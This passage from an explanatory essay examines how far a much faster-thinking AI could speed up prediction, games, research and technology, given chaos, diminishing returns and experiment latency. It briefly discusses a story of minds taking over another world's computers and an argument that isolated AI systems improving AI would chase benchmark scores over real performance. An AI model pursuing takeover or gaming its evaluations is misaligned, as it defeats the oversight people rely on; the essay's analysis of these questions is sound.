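| N | Reading through a list | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger | 1,000,000,000,000 times larger |
| N² | Comparing every item with every other | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
| N³ | Simulating a block of air in finer detail | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
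| 2^N | Trying every key of N bits | 10 elements more | 20 elements more | 40 elements more |

In the last row, a speedup adds a fixed amount to the size of problem that can be solved, instead of multiplying it. Guessing an N-bit cipher key can take up to 2^N tries, so the cipher's designer can cancel out a trillion-fold speedup by making the key 40 bits longer, about as much data as a five-letter word. Looking ahead in a game also gets exponentially harder with each turn. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead means judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means judging a million. In that game, a million-fold speedup lets a player look six turns further, and a trillion-fold speedup twelve.

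Weather simulation belongs in the N³ row, since doubling a model's resolution takes about eight times the computing. In 2016 the model at Europe's main forecasting centre divided the atmosphere into blocks 9 kilometres wide. A million-fold speedup could shrink the blocks to 90 metres, and a trillion-fold speedup to 90 centimetres. Smaller blocks would help forecasters represent mountains and storms, but they would not extend forecasts by nearly as large a factor, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

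### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time τ, then

error after time t = starting error × e^(t/τ)

A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens at

forecast horizon = τ × ln(E ÷ starting error)

Making the starting error s times smaller extends the prediction horizon by τ × ln s, where τ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e. A million-fold improvement adds about 14τ, and a trillion-fold improvement adds about 28τ. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) calls these logarithmic returns.

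Even this overstates what a fast thinker gains, because thinking does not reduce the error in its starting measurements. Carrying more digits through a calculation, for example, does not make a thermometer reading more accurate. Once the calculation errors are smaller than the measurement errors, further calculation adds almost nothing.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a case that needs only simple geometry. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the next. Two balls that start a tiny distance apart hit the first disk at slightly different points on its curve, leave at slightly different angles, and drift apart on the way to the next disk. With these dimensions, the gap grows about fivefold at each bounce. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre (an assumed figure)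 can predict three bounces. A player who can place it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, can predict about 12. Quantum uncertainty prevents any player, however intelligent, from predicting many more.

Heninger and Johnson put the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. Meteorologists more often say two weeks, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that figure. Its method takes past weather and adjusts the starting conditions until GraphCast, an AI weather model, predicts what followed well for at least 33 days. The adjusted conditions also improved a second model's forecasts, but by less, which suggests that part of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's own errors. Starting conditions that would double the two-week limit therefore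 seem to exist, but the method finds them using the later weather, which a forecaster doesn't have.

Forecasting models add errors of their own. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that reducing the resulting uncertainty takes exponentially more computing, and that past a certain horizon more computing doesn't help at all. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead its own predictions hold.

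How much this matters depends on what the mind is trying to do. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that chaotic systems can also be steered, because a tiny push grows into a large effect. But a mind must know the system's present state to choose the right push, and must keep measuring to stay on course, so steering takes new information as well as thought. A mind can also avoid the chaos. According to AI Impacts, professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, away from the parts of the table where its motion is unpredictable. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but argues that a superintelligence could outsmart humanity within them. That seems right, since people face the same limits, but a million-fold speedup may still barely improve forecasts of chaotic systems.

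### Chess and Go

Games give the cleanest measure of how much extra thinking time helps, because a program can play against a copy of itself that has less time. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent on average, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

fastgm, in *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, reported eight matches of 3,000 games each. In every match the program Komodo 9.3 played itself with twice as much time on one side. Over the whole series, the average time for a move rose from a fifth of a second to 50 seconds. The successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

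The program's search depth rose by about 1.8 half-moves for each doubling, as we would expect if the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. But each extra half-move won fewer games, probably because the slower side was making fewer mistakes for the faster side to exploit. Another member of the forum fitted the results with a curve that levels off 863 points above the starting strength. The eight doublings had gained 766 of those points, so by this curve a million-fold and a trillion-fold speedup would add almost exactly the same strength. The ceiling is only an extrapolation, but if anything it is too high, since the curve overestimated the last two results by about 20 points each.

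Other programs show the same flattening. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish chess project, reports that eight times the thinking time added 218 points to an older version of the program, or about 73 for each doubling. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural network that plays at 1,658 points without searching ahead and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points of the gain, and the next 90,000 added 137.

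Extending a rule of thumb from a short range to a long one is therefore risky. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's Elo gains into equivalent speedups at a constant rate of about 99 points per doubling of speed. This may be a fair approximation over a modest range, but for a million-fold speedup it implies a gain of nearly 2,000 points, more than twice Komodo's apparent ceiling.

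Go seems to leave more room for improvement. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the rating of the program KataGo rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its search. Simulating 8 lines of play per move adds about 325 points to its rating without search, and simulating 512 adds about 1,762, so each doubling between 8 and 512 adds about 240 points. The added search takes the program from the level of a weak professional to more than 600 points above the best human. These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and the measured range of search is far short of a million-fold.

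These curves clearly show diminishing returns in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's ratio of points won to points lost by ten. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the thinking adds an average of 242 Elo points for chess programs, which multiplies the ratio by about four. If every further tenfold increase did the same, a million times the thinking would multiply the ratio by about 4,300.

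In the board game Hex, the returns may be greater still. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) suggests that each program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its computing, and that the program with the better strategy wins. A program with s times its opponent's computing would then win about s games for every one it lost. The linear claim would hold by that measure, although the program's Elo rating would still rise only with the logarithm of s. Whether the returns to thinking speed are high or low therefore depends on what is being counted.

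### A trillion-fold increase in computing

The computing power of America's national weather forecasters grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, according to Thompson and colleagues. They compared this growth with the accuracy of forecasts, and made similar comparisons for chess, Go and protein folding (working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence).

| Task | Improvement that goes with ten times the computing | Range of computing |
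|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 100 million-fold |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 100 billion-fold |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | Nearly trillion-fold |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy | 100,000-fold |

The average error in a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. This improvement was valuable, since one estimate values weather forecasts at more than $30 billion a year to the American economy, but it took an enormous increase in calculation to roughly halve the error. The trend also cannot continue for long. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in calculation, another billion-fold increase would bring the error to zero, which is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic.

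These figures probably overstate what computing power achieved by itself. They compare successive systems over decades in which programmers also found better algorithms and forecasters gained satellites and better instruments. Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance to computing power, but a statistical comparison can't fully separate the effect of computing power from that of other improvements made at the same time. The figure for proteins is based on only five models.

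They also studied oil exploration, where companies use computers to turn seismic measurements into pictures of the rock. A tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's rate of successful offshore exploratory wells, after they adjusted for the easier wells running out. Gains that large can't continue, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Also, of the four companies they planned to study, only BP had data good enough to use. Still, the result suggests that more computing can help a lot for a while if a company has informative data but lacks the computing to interpret them.

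### When AI models reason for longer

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to more thinking time is more test-time compute. Developers usually provide it by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, and this generally improves results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for cases where it doesn't.

The first test was a simple counting question. The model reads "you have an apple and an orange", then some irrelevant material, and then has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. When the irrelevant material was mathematical, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. When the material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. In their written reasoning, models started on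 the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details.

OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractions, and it improved on the questions with code when it reasoned for longer. But it tended to mistake an easy question for a hard one if the wording resembled a famous paradox. Adding irrelevant material could even help it, apparently by making the resemblance less obvious. When the task was to predict students' grades, longer reasoning made several models rely less on sensible assumptions and more on plausible but misleading clues, though a few worked examples largely corrected this.

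Gema and colleagues used two set-ups. In one, they told the models how much to think. In the other, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second gives weaker evidence, because a long answer may be a sign that the model was already confused rather than the cause of its mistake. The most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 70 to 30 per cent for DeepSeek R1, appeared only in that set-up. On logic puzzles, most models did worse in their longer answers, but several did better when told to think for longer.

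The tests also came from a deliberate search for failures, and the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. The decline also seems to depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's accuracy in answering questions about sound collapsed when it reasoned at length. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, its accuracy rose to 76.5 per cent as it reasoned longer. Adding a penalty for needless thinking raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

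So longer thinking doesn't necessarily make a mind worse, but a mind can have a best length of thinking for a given problem, beyond which more time may be useless or harmful. A fast thinker can avoid the harm if it can tell when to stop. None of these experiments comes near a million-fold increase in thinking. Gema and colleagues' example reasoning budgets range from zero to 4,096 tokens, and a million times the largest would be about four billion.

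### Can time make up for ability?

Suppose a mind has a probability q of solving a problem in one attempt, and can recognise a correct answer when it finds one, as a mathematician can check a proof. If its attempts are independent, its chance of success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success (q), a mind fast enough to make a million attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If q is one in a trillion, a million attempts raise the chance to only about one in a million, and if q is zero, no number of attempts is enough. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones seldom are, because a mind tends to repeat its mistakes.

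Vinge's imagined fast-thinking dog has a q of zero, but he added that cleverly rewiring its mind before speeding it up might change the result. Even a small improvement in ability can help a fast mind a great deal if it raises q from zero to one in a million.

A general-purpose computer with unlimited time and memory can carry out any calculation that another computer can, provided it has the right program. This is a theoretical reason to think that time could make up for any lack of ability, but it doesn't apply to the dog, which lacks the right program. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* applies the theorem to an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, which could perhaps come to understand human civilisation. The understanding would be in the notebooks, however, and someone would have to set up the ant to use them well.

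In chess, we can measure how much extra time a weaker program needs to match a stronger one. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds for a game (plus a tenth of a second per move), Stockfish 14, released about three years earlier, needs about six times as long to play equally well. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long. The better program's advantage grows as both get more time, so a weaker mind that relies on speed needs an even greater speed advantage on problems that reward long thought.

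*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also compares its main network with a much smaller one trained to imitate it. The small network reaches 2,873 points with 100,000 searches a move, while the main network reaches 3,114 with only 10,000. In Hex, however, programs can make up for less training with more search, according to a simple rule. More time can substitute for ability over some range, but how much more is needed depends on the task.

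*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts and AI agents on more varied work, using the same open-ended problems in machine-learning research for both. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from each additional hour.

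These problems involved running programs as well as thinking, so the comparison isn't a pure test of longer thought. The results are also dated, and don't show whether or where the two curves would cross for the agents of 2026. They are still a reason to measure a mind at more than one time limit. A faster mind moves along the same curve in less time, so if the curve goes flat after two hours, a thousandfold speedup only gets the mind to that level of performance sooner.

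### Gwern's reply to the argument from difficulty

The writer Ramez Naam used arithmetic like that in this section's first table to argue that superhuman AI would not transform the world overnight. He pointed out that computing has become trillions of times cheaper since the 1950s, but simulating chemistry is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size. He suggested that designing minds might be similar. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself.

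Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such an AI could copy itself, and so get an equally intelligent mind with very little work. He also objects more broadly that the steep formulas usually describe solving the worst case exactly with a general method, which people rarely need to do. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a famously hard problem. With a method whose steps double for every extra city, a trillion-fold speedup adds only 40 cities. Yet specialists have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. A delivery company can do without that last fraction of a per cent, which may take an enormous amount of computing to gain.

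Protein folding, another of Naam's examples, shows this more clearly. A moderate-sized protein might have 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to search through even with a trillion-fold speedup. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, succeeded in predicting protein shapes by learning patterns from proteins whose shapes were already known.

This is strong evidence that the exponential row of the table doesn't settle how hard a practical problem is. But better methods overcame the difficulty in these cases, and raw speed helps only if it leads a mind to such methods sooner. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach the same nominal search depth of 49. For a search like this, a few years of better ideas did as much as a speedup of several hundred times. How quickly a fast mind would have such ideas depends on how much testing they need.

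A mind can also change a hard problem into an easier one. If a warehouse robot navigates poorly, engineers can put lines or barcodes on the floor to guide it. Spies who can't break a cipher may steal the key or tamper with the target's computer before it is delivered. These solutions avoid the exponential row entirely, but many of them require someone to act in the world and wait for the result.

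Finally, Gwern argues that a small improvement in performance can have large consequences. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3,358, and the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The 476-point gap gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. A slight edge on each move can therefore make a large difference to the outcome of a contest where the winner takes everything.

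Together with the chess measurements, this argument shows why a speedup can be decisive even though the linear claim is false. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a program equal to Carlsen would need about 93 times as much computing to gain 476 points. A hundredfold speedup would therefore be enough to beat him in nearly every match, and raising it to a million-fold could win the program at most the remaining 0.2 per cent of matches.

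## Why does a fast thinker still need feedback?

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole board, a biologist studying why cells age can't see everything that matters. When facts are missing, more thinking may produce better guesses, but it doesn't show which guess is true. To find out, a mind has to act, wait for the result and use it to choose the next action. One such cycle is a round, and the wall-clock time spent waiting for the result is the latency, L.

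### Facts that no record contains

Suppose a survey finds that people who sleep badly tend to be anxious. Anxiety may disturb their sleep, or bad sleep may make them anxious. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so a larger survey would measure it more precisely without showing which causes the other. An experiment could test whether sleep affects anxiety by improving the sleep of people chosen at random and measuring whether their anxiety falls.

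*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to identify every causal link among N variables. If researchers can randomise any number of variables in each experiment, they need at most log₂ N + 1 experiments, rounded down, which is ten for a thousand variables. If they can randomise only one variable at a time, they may need N − 1, or 999. These figures assume that there are no causal loops, no hidden factor influences more than one variable, and the data show every statistical dependence.

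These are worst cases, and a record sometimes determines more. If two variables have no connection with each other but each is correlated with a third, then under the same assumptions both must be causes of the third. A mind that knows this can infer the direction of cause from the survey alone. But when several causal explanations fit the record equally well, a million years of studying it won't show which one is true.

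### Errors in a long chain of reasoning

Feedback also catches mistakes. If each step in a chain of reasoning has a probability ε of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance that n steps all succeed is

(1 − ε)^n

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) derives a rule of this kind for questions that a language model can answer only by combining several facts. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, a chain of 10,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 100,000 has about one chance in 22,000. At one step a second, a person would take nearly three hours to complete 10,000 steps. A mind a million times faster with the same error rate would take a hundredth of a second, so it could make a mistake before anyone had time to notice.

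*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving language models all the knowledge and the plan they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier ones. Larger models completed more steps, and reasoning before answering reduced the effect of earlier mistakes. A small gain in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the number of steps a mind can take with an even chance of no mistake from 69 to 693. But *LEAD* (2026) argues that errors still build up in larger models, and that long tasks need to be broken into parts.

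A mind can correct some of its errors without outside help. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), AI agents that chose whichever next step looked best rarely recovered from an early mistake, even in environments where every action had a predictable result. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole courses of action recovered much more consistently. The formula above is therefore too pessimistic for a mind that checks its work. But checking the reasoning doesn't reveal a false premise. An engineer who starts with too high a figure for the strength of a steel beam can repeat the calculations a million times and still design a bridge that is too weak.

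### The shortest possible project

Suppose a project needs C years of thinking at human speed and R rounds that must follow one another, each with latency L. A mind with speedup factor s finishes it in

C/s + R × L

A larger s shrinks only the first term, so the project takes at least R × L, which is the slow part in Amdahl's law. (If the rounds have different latencies, their sum replaces R × L.)

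R counts only the rounds that must be done one after another. In Eberhardt and colleagues' design, researchers can decide in advance which variables to randomise in each of the ten experiments. With enough equipment, they could start all ten on the same day, and R would be 1.

Drug development usually has more rounds of testing, because researchers use the results in cells to choose what to give animals, and the results in animals to choose what to give people.

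| Stage | Rounds | Latency of each | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on cells | 5 | 3 days | 15 days |
| Studies in rats | 2 | 90 days | 180 days |
| First trial in people | 1 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Trial to find the right dose | 1 | 180 days | 180 days |
| Large trial | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| Whole project | 10 | | 830 days |

Such tests commonly last three days in a dish and 90 days in rats. Human trials vary widely in length, and the numbers of rounds here are assumptions. The table also leaves out the time needed to make the drug, recruit patients and get approval.

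If the human team also spends five years thinking, the project takes 7.3 years. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster does five years of thinking in less than two days, and one that thinks a million times faster does it in less than three minutes. Either mind finishes the project in about 2.3 years, 3.2 times as fast as the human team, and thinking a trillion times faster would save less than three minutes more.

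The million-fold mind would spend 2.3 million subjective years waiting, and might use that time to make some rounds unnecessary. If it could predict the results of all five cell tests, the project would be 15 days shorter. Predicting the large trial well enough to skip it would save a year, but a wrong prediction in that round could harm the most people.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email, and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thought that not much would happen the next day. He gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that intelligence alone can solve such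 problems, and argued against it in four steps:

1. Existing knowledge doesn't contain the answers. Nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it.
2. Only experiments can supply what is missing. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
3. Experiments on living things take calendar time. They need days at the very least and often years, and nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism.
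4. Simulations don't remove the wait, because researchers have to test them against the real thing, at the real thing's pace.

Kelly (2017) added in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. He also pointed out that experiments produce contradictory data, which require further experiments. These further experiments make R larger than 1.

Kelly concluded that there would be no instant discoveries in the first minute, day or even year of superhuman AI, though he accepted that AI could speed up science considerably. His premises support a minimum duration but don't establish its length. A hundred rounds take about three months if each lasts a day, and a century if each lasts a year. His advice that readers needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetime depends on which of these is closer to the truth, but he estimates neither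 the number of rounds (R) nor the length of each (L).

### Anissimov's reply

The futurist writer Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013). He thought the disagreement came down to how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can be run faster than people are used to.

He argued that people often fail to use the data they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. He also cited a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. He suggested that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover.

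The balloon is a good example of an overlooked possibility. The portrait is weaker evidence, because the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. The 168 bits only had to distinguish his face from others the participants remembered. Someone who had never seen him would have learned very little from those bits, and a scientist studying an unknown disease is in the same position.

Anissimov pointed out that the Second World War produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years, although cells and chemicals reacted no faster than before. He guessed that innovation was three or four times faster than in peacetime, but admitted that the figure was subjective. He proposed that an AI could run experiments faster, learn more from each one, choose better ones, and run many at once. As an example of running many at once, he described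 a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

Anissimov accepted that an AI would still need physical experiments to check its models, so he and Kelly agree more than the tone of their essays suggests. Choosing better experiments can reduce R, and sometimes running many at once can too. Only faster experiments reduce L. Anissimov's remark that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds describes the mind's own clock, which affects neither R nor L.

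### How much can a mind learn from a falling apple?

In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a message of about 4.2 million bits. The message takes about seven weeks to arrive. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, spends ten years analysing it and is left with two theories. One is that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a simple computer program.

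The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein came nowhere near extracting all the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. In the story, humans eventually use the same ability to learn a lot from little data to take over the computers of the message's senders, and then their world. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, so the speedup s is about 60 billion.

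Yudkowsky also gives the theoretical limit on learning from data. On average, one bit of evidence eliminates at most half of the remaining probability, so at best, 20 bits can single out one of a million equally likely theories. A few seconds of video contain many millions of bits. If every bit were relevant, data would rarely run short, but he adds that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

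Most of the objections from titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, concern that condition. The first few frames of a video of a falling apple reveal a lot, including that objects exist and speed up as they fall, but the 2,001st frame reveals almost nothing new. Nor does the video show that masses attract each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error, but neither movement would show up on a webcam.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

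titotal also illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer-generated. The programs behind them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that deduced either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Part of the dispute is about what the claim means. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration, while titotal took him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. Thinking of a theory takes only mathematics, but showing that it is true takes observations that would have come out differently if it were false. In the story, a second picture arrives after ten years, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory over its rival. Ten years later, a third picture forces a major revision of the equations.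 Even brilliant people with a decade to think about each picture have to wait for the next one to find out where they were wrong.

### How many rounds remain?

Yudkowsky writes mostly about how much can be inferred from existing data, and Kelly mostly about how long the remaining experiments take. Both can be right. A mind might extract everything from existing records and still have to wait a year for one trial, while another might start with almost no data but need only a thousand one-second tests.

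A simple formula relates the two. Suppose that, after a mind has made the best use of existing data, H possibilities remain, and that each round can come out in m different ways. However well the mind chooses its tests, the least helpful result of a round may leave at least H/m possibilities. In the worst case, the number of rounds is therefore at least

R ≥ log H ÷ log m

Better use of existing data lowers H, and running more tests in each round can raise m. If H is a million and each round has two possible results, R is 20. A mind that could narrow the million to a thousand by thought alone would still need 10 rounds. If thought reduced H to one, the mind would need no rounds, except perhaps to confirm that it was right.

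Protein folding shows how far H can fall. AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structures of natural proteins using existing measurements, so that part of the scenario Kelly mocked has held up fairly well. But those measurements came from decades of laboratory work, in which researchers had already gone through the rounds of experiments.

### Replacing rounds with parallel tests

Suppose a chemist has a million doses of a drug, ordered by strength, and wants to find the lowest one that works. Each test shows whether a dose works. If the chemist runs one test at a time and always tries the middle of the remaining range, each test halves the range, so 20 tests are enough.

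By running 99 tests at once, the chemist can divide the million doses into 100 groups of 10,000 and find the right group in one round. A second round narrows the 10,000 to 100, and a third finds the dose, for a total of 297 tests.

| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Duration if a round takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 months |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 3 months |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 2 months |
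| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 1 month |

The table doesn't include thinking speed, since even a person could plan these tests in minutes. Saving time by using fewer rounds sharply increases the number of tests. Going from 20 rounds to 3 takes about 15 times as many tests, and going from 2 rounds to 1 takes 500 times as many. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) proved in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* that the number of tests in a search of this kind grows in proportion to k × n^(1/k), where k is the number of rounds and n the number of candidates.

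The trade-off is different if the candidates have no order. Suppose one of a million unrelated compounds works, and each test rules out only the compound tested. Testing them one at a time takes half a million tests on average, each in its own round. Testing them all in one round takes a million tests, so going one at a time saves only about half the tests. A laboratory with 652 of the machines Anissimov described could test them all in a single cycle.

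In other problems, parallel tests barely help. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with sharp creases, in a space of many dimensions. They built surfaces in layers, each hidden until the search has dealt with the one before. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and making many measurements in each round doesn't improve on making one. This holds even if the number of measurements per round is any fixed power of the number of dimensions, as long as the number of rounds is well below the cube root of the number of dimensions. Arkadi Nemirovski proved a very similar result in 1994, as Balkanski and Singer acknowledge.

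They contrast this with choosing the best set of items when each addition contributes less than the last, as when a city places a limited number of air-quality sensors. If the city will accept a result within a fixed fraction of the best, running tests in parallel cuts the number of rounds from roughly n to roughly log n, where n is the number of items to choose from.

These theorems describe worst cases, in which the searcher knows nothing about the problem except the test results, and a real scientist usually knows more. But the theorems still show that the number of tests a project needs is a poor guide to how long it must take. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (2023) sets a limit on the number of rounds and looks for the fewest experiments needed within that limit, because a research institute may be able to run a batch of experiments at once but lose time whenever its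 scientists have to meet and plan the next batch.

### Can an AI improve without outside feedback?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that if AI systems in a data centre took over the work of improving AI, they would soon lose touch with reality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Working in isolation, the systems would have to judge each new version by its benchmark scores. The scores would keep rising, but performance on real tasks might not.

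Reed thinks the systems would also have little to practise on. For most jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps people took. Training a model on it is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. Simulated practice wouldn't solve the problem, because the systems couldn't tell whether the simulation was right. Some data don't exist until a product goes on sale and customers decide whether to buy it. Reed compares the isolated AI to himself preparing for a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning alone, and his plans fail within about five minutes of play.

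His main evidence is a finding he cites about SWE-bench, a test in which AI models fix bugs in real software. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This shows a gap between a model's score and the quality of its fixes, but his argument depends on the gap widening as models improve, which the finding doesn't show.

Capable systems may also detect some of the drift. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which AI models had to rely on a faulty simulator. He reports that when the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. They measured where the simulator was accurate and adjusted their estimates accordingly. That is a good defence against a bad simulator, but measuring a simulator's accuracy requires something outside it for comparison.

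Reed's argument is harder to defend for mathematics and much of software, and Reed accepts that coding is an exception. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof, and a programmer can run code to see whether it passes its tests. These tasks still need feedback, but it comes from inside the computer, so L may be a second or less. A thousand rounds of one second each take 17 minutes, compared with nearly three years for a thousand rounds of one day. An AI could therefore improve a lot at such tasks without feedback from outside the data centre. A reader of Reed's essay added that companies will keep deploying AI in the easier industries anyway and collect the missing data as they do.

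A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem its author meant to prove. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, as the SWE-bench maintainers' objections show. An AI that can write correct programs in seconds may still have to wait for users to try them to learn whether they meet the users' needs.

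## Can a fast thinker make the world answer faster?

A project with R rounds of latency L takes at least R × L, but a fast thinker may be able to reduce both numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (2025), another page of the online supplement to their book. They accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce new technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for experiments. But they expect such minds to notice when waiting had become the main obstacle and work to reduce it.

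They illustrate the limit with a three-hour shopping trip. The shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster. To do better, the shopper has to spend less time in the shop. If a well-organised list halves that hour, the trip by car takes 42 minutes, which is 4.3 times faster than the original.

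The drug project in the previous section took five years of thinking and 830 days of waiting. If better methods cut the waiting to 83 days, a million-fold mind would finish about 32 times sooner than the human team, instead of 3.2 times. To finish a million times sooner, it would need to cut the waiting to 72 seconds.

### Doing without a test

Sometimes old observations are enough to answer a question. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity, which they say was not tested on new data for eight years, until the solar eclipse of May 1919. They must be counting from 1911, when Einstein predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, since he didn't finish the theory until November 1915. His 1911 prediction was half the correct size. He corrected it in 1915, before anyone had measured the bending, and found that the new theory also explained a drift in Mercury's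 orbit that had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years. This history supports their point, because Einstein fixed the mistake with careful thought and old data, without a new experiment.

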